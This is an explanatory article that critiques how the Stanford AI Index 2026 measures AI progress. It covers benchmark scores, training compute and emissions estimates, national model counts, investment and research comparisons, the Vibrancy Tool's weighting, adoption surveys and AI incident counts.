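### How quickly do the figures go out of date?

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose from 8.8% in the 2025 edition of the AI Index to 38.3% in the 2026 edition. Anyone who relied on the older report until April 2026 was using a figure less than a quarter of the newer one.

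Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. The 2026 edition gives a best score of 31.3% on Tier 4, the hardest part of this mathematics test. In September 2026, five months after that edition came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

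Stanford HAI warns that newer models may have surpassed the scores in the AI Index. The yearly report is still a useful record of how performance changed over time, but a poor source for what the best model can do today.

### How does anyone know what a model took to train?

Much of what the Index reports about training is an estimate, because the companies have stopped publishing the details. Stanford HAI says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the parameter counts, training data sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

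The Index's figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, which uses one of three methods to estimate the number when a developer doesn't report it. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. For example, if 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second ran for 100 days at 40% of capacity, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the chips actually ran at 30%, that estimate would be a third too high.

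The second method counts arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of one). Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on roughly 300 billion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

When Epoch lacks the information for either calculation, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This method overestimates compute when a company finds a better way to train, because its model then scores higher than others that used the same amount.

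Jared Kaplan writes in his December 2026 post on pacing the frontier that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, suggesting that such errors are common. If better algorithms matter as much as he says, an estimate based on benchmark scores would be too high, though the other two methods can also overestimate compute. The Index team concedes that it cannot fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese training compute, because American developers don't report theirs. If outsiders overestimate other American companies' compute as they have Anthropic's, the real difference is smaller than the Index's chart shows.

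The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs. An outside estimate would normally start from the same chips and hours, so any mistake about the hardware would also make the cost estimate wrong. The invented run above used 24 million chip-hours, which would cost $48 million at $2 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments.

The same is true of emissions. The Index's headline figure is an estimated 72,816 tons of CO2 equivalent from training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. To make such estimates, the Index team enters the chip type, number of chip-hours, cloud provider and region into a public calculator, which works out the electricity used and the resulting emissions.

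The team uses substitutes for several of these inputs because it doesn't have the actual figures. It treats newer chips such as Nvidia's H100 as A100s, an older model. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the A100 at up to 400, so applying the A100's power to hours run on H100s could make the result more than 40% too low. The team also infers the region from where a company's staff work, which can be far from its data centre. xAI had its offices in California and its main data centre in Tennessee, and the appendix doesn't record which region the team used for Grok 4. The method leaves out chip manufacturing, idle equipment and all use of the model after training.

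The total is plausible. Assuming a reasonable 0.35 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, 72,816 tons would correspond to about 208 gigawatt-hours. A site drawing 100 megawatts would use that much in 87 days, and Stanford HAI estimates that the previous model, Grok 3, needed more than 100 megawatts. But a calculation with this many substitutions cannot be accurate to the nearest ton, so "tens of thousands of tons" would be a fairer way to report the total.

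## How does the AI Index compare countries and measure AI's spread and harms?

To compare countries, the AI Index team has to decide what counts as AI and which country each model, dollar or paper belongs to. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), written by people behind the Index, identifies six general challenges from more than 40 presentations at a 2019 Stanford workshop. According to Stanford HAI's interview with the three, *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI*, the workshop addressed how to define AI and whether there were any agreed measures of its benefits and risks.

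The Index still has no single definition of AI, because each data supplier uses its own. Quid searches company profiles for phrases such as "machine learning". Lightcast, which supplies the data on jobs, counts a job as an AI job if the advert mentions any of more than 300 skills. The list includes "Servomotor", "Interactive Kiosk" and "Sorting Algorithm", so some of the jobs it counts probably have little to do with AI.

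### Which countries produce the most notable models?

The Index takes its model counts from Epoch AI's list of notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, or cost more to train than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A model also qualifies if it was the best at some task of real interest or was historically important. Epoch's staff can add other models they judge equally notable.

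These criteria change over time. In the older *Epoch Database Guide*, 1,000 citations were enough. The cost threshold also rises with the price of the most expensive model, so a developer that spends the same amount every year could drop off the list.

For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 59 notable models from the US, 35 from China, eight from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong. A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author from an institution based there. Some models count for more than one country, so the country figures add up to 107, although the list has only 102 models for the year. Google had 14 models and its DeepMind laboratory has its headquarters in London, but Britain has only one model, presumably because the rule goes by where the institution is based rather than where the author works.

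The first version of the 2026 edition, released on 13 April, had lower counts of 50 for the US, 30 for China and five for South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. According to DigitalToday, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said the report had omissions and asked for another check. Ten days after publication, the ministry announced that Stanford would raise the Korean count to eight. Five of the eight came from a government programme to develop Korean models.

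The ministry took the correction as recognition of the models' performance. But a model can qualify on its training cost alone, so being listed doesn't necessarily mean it performs well. The revised edition uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 22 April. The same revision raised the American count by nine, which is more than South Korea's total. Epoch warns that it can take months to add less prominent models.

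Late additions also make it risky to compare editions. Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 edition that releases fell in every major region. Comparing the US counts across editions instead suggests a rise of almost half, from 40 notable models for 2024 to 59 for 2025. The 40 comes from the 2025 edition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model*, and Epoch has since added many more models for 2024. The reported fall may itself be out of date, because a chart in the same chapter shows 98 models for 2024 and 102 for 2025. The team may have updated the charts after the correction without changing the text.

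Governments still use these rankings. On 14 April, MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026) summarised a statement by the Korean ministry publicising the country's rise from fourth place to third in a year. South Korea had tied for fourth with three other countries, and each of the four had one model. The ministry also pointed to South Korea's first place in AI patents per person. For that measure, the Index team assigns each patent to the authority that first granted it, so a foreign company's invention can count as Korean.

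### How far ahead is American investment?

Quid searches more than eight million company profiles for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". To measure private investment, it counts financing deals, such as venture capital rounds, in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. By this measure, American AI companies received $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies received.

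A few very large deals account for much of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion round is more than three times the Chinese figure, and would make up 14% of the American total if Quid counted the whole sum in 2025. The measure also leaves out what established companies spend from their own earnings. Google's capital expenditure was more than $150 billion in 2025, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba pay for their own data centres too.

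The measure also misses Chinese government guidance funds, which are state-backed and meant to earn a return while serving the government's strategic aims. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and concludes that private investment alone likely understates Chinese spending. Lynch mentions only the $912 billion that the funds invested across all industries, which could lead readers to overestimate the missing amount.

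The $184 billion covers the 24 years through 2023, so it can't be added directly to China's total for 2025. Adding its annual average of $7.7 billion instead would cut the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 14 to 1, though the funds may well have spent more than average in recent years.

Since 2013, private investors have put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Adding the full $184 billion in state money to the Chinese total reduces the ratio to 2.4 to 1. That probably overcorrects, since some of the state money came before 2013 and guidance funds may have invested in rounds that Quid already counts. The United States still leads after each of these adjustments, but the 23 to 1 ratio doesn't reliably measure the size of its lead.

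### Did China's share of AI research fall?

To count publications, the Index team starts with computer science papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The team then uses a program to identify the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. The count includes only English-language publications, and it can leave out research that applies AI to another field if OpenAlex doesn't class that research as computer science.

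The 2026 edition's main chart shows about 258,000 AI publications for 2024. The next chart divides them into journals, conferences and other types, and its figures add up to about 264,000. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but some papers may count under two types.

Changes to the classifier can have a larger effect. The January 2025 version of its topic list added more than 150 AI subjects, bringing the total to 2,369. A longer list can pick up papers that the old one missed. Reclassifying papers from every year with the same list keeps the trend within one edition consistent, but a reader who compares one year from an old edition with the next year from a new one may mistake the effect of the longer list for growth in research.

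Missing data are also a problem. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) credited China with 23.2% of AI publications in 2023, and the 2026 edition gave it 17.8% for 2024. But the share of papers with no known country rose to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects changes in the catalogue's data. Among papers whose country is known, China's share was about 29%. With so many papers unassigned, the two editions can't show whether China's share really fell.

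A similar problem affects the Index's finding that the US has more AI talent than any other country. The data on researchers and developers appear to come from Zeki, a company that describes its dataset as covering top AI talent outside China. If so, the comparison leaves out China, the most obvious rival to the US.

Stanford HAI also reports that the number of these people moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. These percentages imply that the number had already fallen about 45% before the last year. Zeki relies partly on career profiles, which people often update late, and assumes that people have not moved until they update their profiles. This would make recent moves look rarer than they are, so the 80% figure needs another year of data before anyone relies on it.

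### How does the Global AI Vibrancy Tool rank countries?

The Index's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines many such measures into a composite index, a weighted sum of indicators put on a common scale. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. In the ranking for 2023, the US came first by a wide margin, followed by China and the UK.

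Dollars and research papers need a common scale before anyone can add them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives the method for an earlier version, which scores each indicator from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

One very high value can push every other country towards the bottom of this scale. If the lowest private investment in 2025 were zero, the US would score 100, China 4.3 and the UK 2.1, and doubling the UK's investment would raise its score by only about two points.

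The 2021 formula then multiplies each score by its weights and divides by the number of indicators available for the country, so missing data can raise a country's score. With equal weights, scores of 80, 80 and 20 average 60. If the 20 were missing, the average would be 80.

The weights can also determine which country ranks first. Suppose country A scores 90 on investment and 30 on research, and country B scores 50 and 60. Country A ranks first if the two measures are weighted equally, but country B does if research is given twice the weight of investment.

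| Weights | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Investment 0.7, research 0.3 | 72 | 53 |
| Investment 0.3, research 0.7 | 48 | 57 |

A leads whenever investment gets more than about 43% of the weight. Whether it should lead depends on what the ranking is for, so calculation alone can't settle it. Fattorini and colleagues set the default weights with a panel of experts and let users change them. The US would probably stay first under most reasonable weights, since it did well on most pillars. China's second place may be less secure. China was strong in research and infrastructure, but the UK led on education and policy, so a user who cares most about education and policy could well put the UK ahead.

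Some indicators are also weak proxies for what they are meant to measure. The tool uses conference submissions to measure responsible AI, though a country's researchers can write many papers on safety while its companies ignore them. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the responsible AI pillar a lower weight. For policy, they count AI laws, national strategies and mentions of AI in legislatures, which shows how active a government is but not whether its laws work.

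### Has half the population adopted generative AI?

One of the AI Index's main findings for 2026 is that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, while the US ranks 24th at 28.3%. Both figures describe the US, though the wording makes 53% sound like a world average.

| Figure | Supplier | Whom it covers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | A survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Whether people say they use generative AI |
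| 28.3% | Microsoft | The US population in the second half of 2025 | AI use estimated from data that Microsoft's products collect |
| 88% | McKinsey | 1,993 respondents in 105 countries | Whether people say their organisation uses AI in at least one business function |

The age range and the survey's name appear in the footnote to the 53% chart but not in the main finding. The 53% figure can't be a world average on Microsoft's measure, because only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore score higher on it. Lynch repeats the misleading pair of numbers and also puts the Emirates at 54%, when the full report gives 64%.

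The two American figures differ partly because one comes from a survey and Microsoft infers the other from its own data. Someone who tried a chatbot twice may well say yes in a survey, and Microsoft's data presumably cover people who rely on other companies' products less well. A small change in the estimates could also shift the American rank, since only 0.4 percentage points separate the US from Denmark in 20th place.

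Stanford HAI also reports that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. The comparison dates the personal computer from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its commercial start in 1995, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. Generative AI spread faster partly because it relied on the two older technologies. Early computers were expensive, while most people who tried ChatGPT already had a device and an internet connection, and could use it for free.

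The 88% for organisations comes from an online survey that McKinsey ran in June and July 2025. It is a share of respondents, not of the world's businesses. Some 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so large companies are heavily overrepresented. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of global GDP, but the appendix mentions no adjustment for company size.

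An organisation also counts as using AI in the survey if just one department uses it. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisations had scaled up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The chapter's list of highlights puts the share of organisations using generative AI at 70%, but its text and chart put it at 79%.

### Are AI incidents becoming more common?

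An AI incident is a reported case of harm or near-harm involving AI, as recorded in a public database. The Index team relies mainly on the AI Incident Database, whose human editors review submissions drawn from journalism and other sources. The database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

The increase shows the database received and accepted more cases. AI may well have caused more harm in 2025, but the count would also rise if journalists took more interest in AI, if more people submitted reports or if the editors worked through them faster. Stanford HAI says the database favours English-language media and highly visible cases, and that its editors revise the totals for earlier years.

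The count also doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous to use. Measuring that would require dividing the incidents by some measure of use. If people used AI 55% more in 2025, the rate of reported incidents would not have changed. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the number of American adults using generative AI rose 21% between 2025 and early 2026, less than the rise in incidents. But existing users may also have used it more often or for riskier tasks, and the database covers other countries and other kinds of AI.

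A simple count also gives every incident the same weight, regardless of its severity or number of victims. The Index's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok and a wave of scams that used deepfakes to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong.

The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in several languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, a yearly rate more than ten times the AI Incident Database's annual total. The monitor's count has also risen sharply, which makes it less likely that the work of one group of editors explains the whole increase. But both databases draw on the news, so greater media attention could raise both counts.
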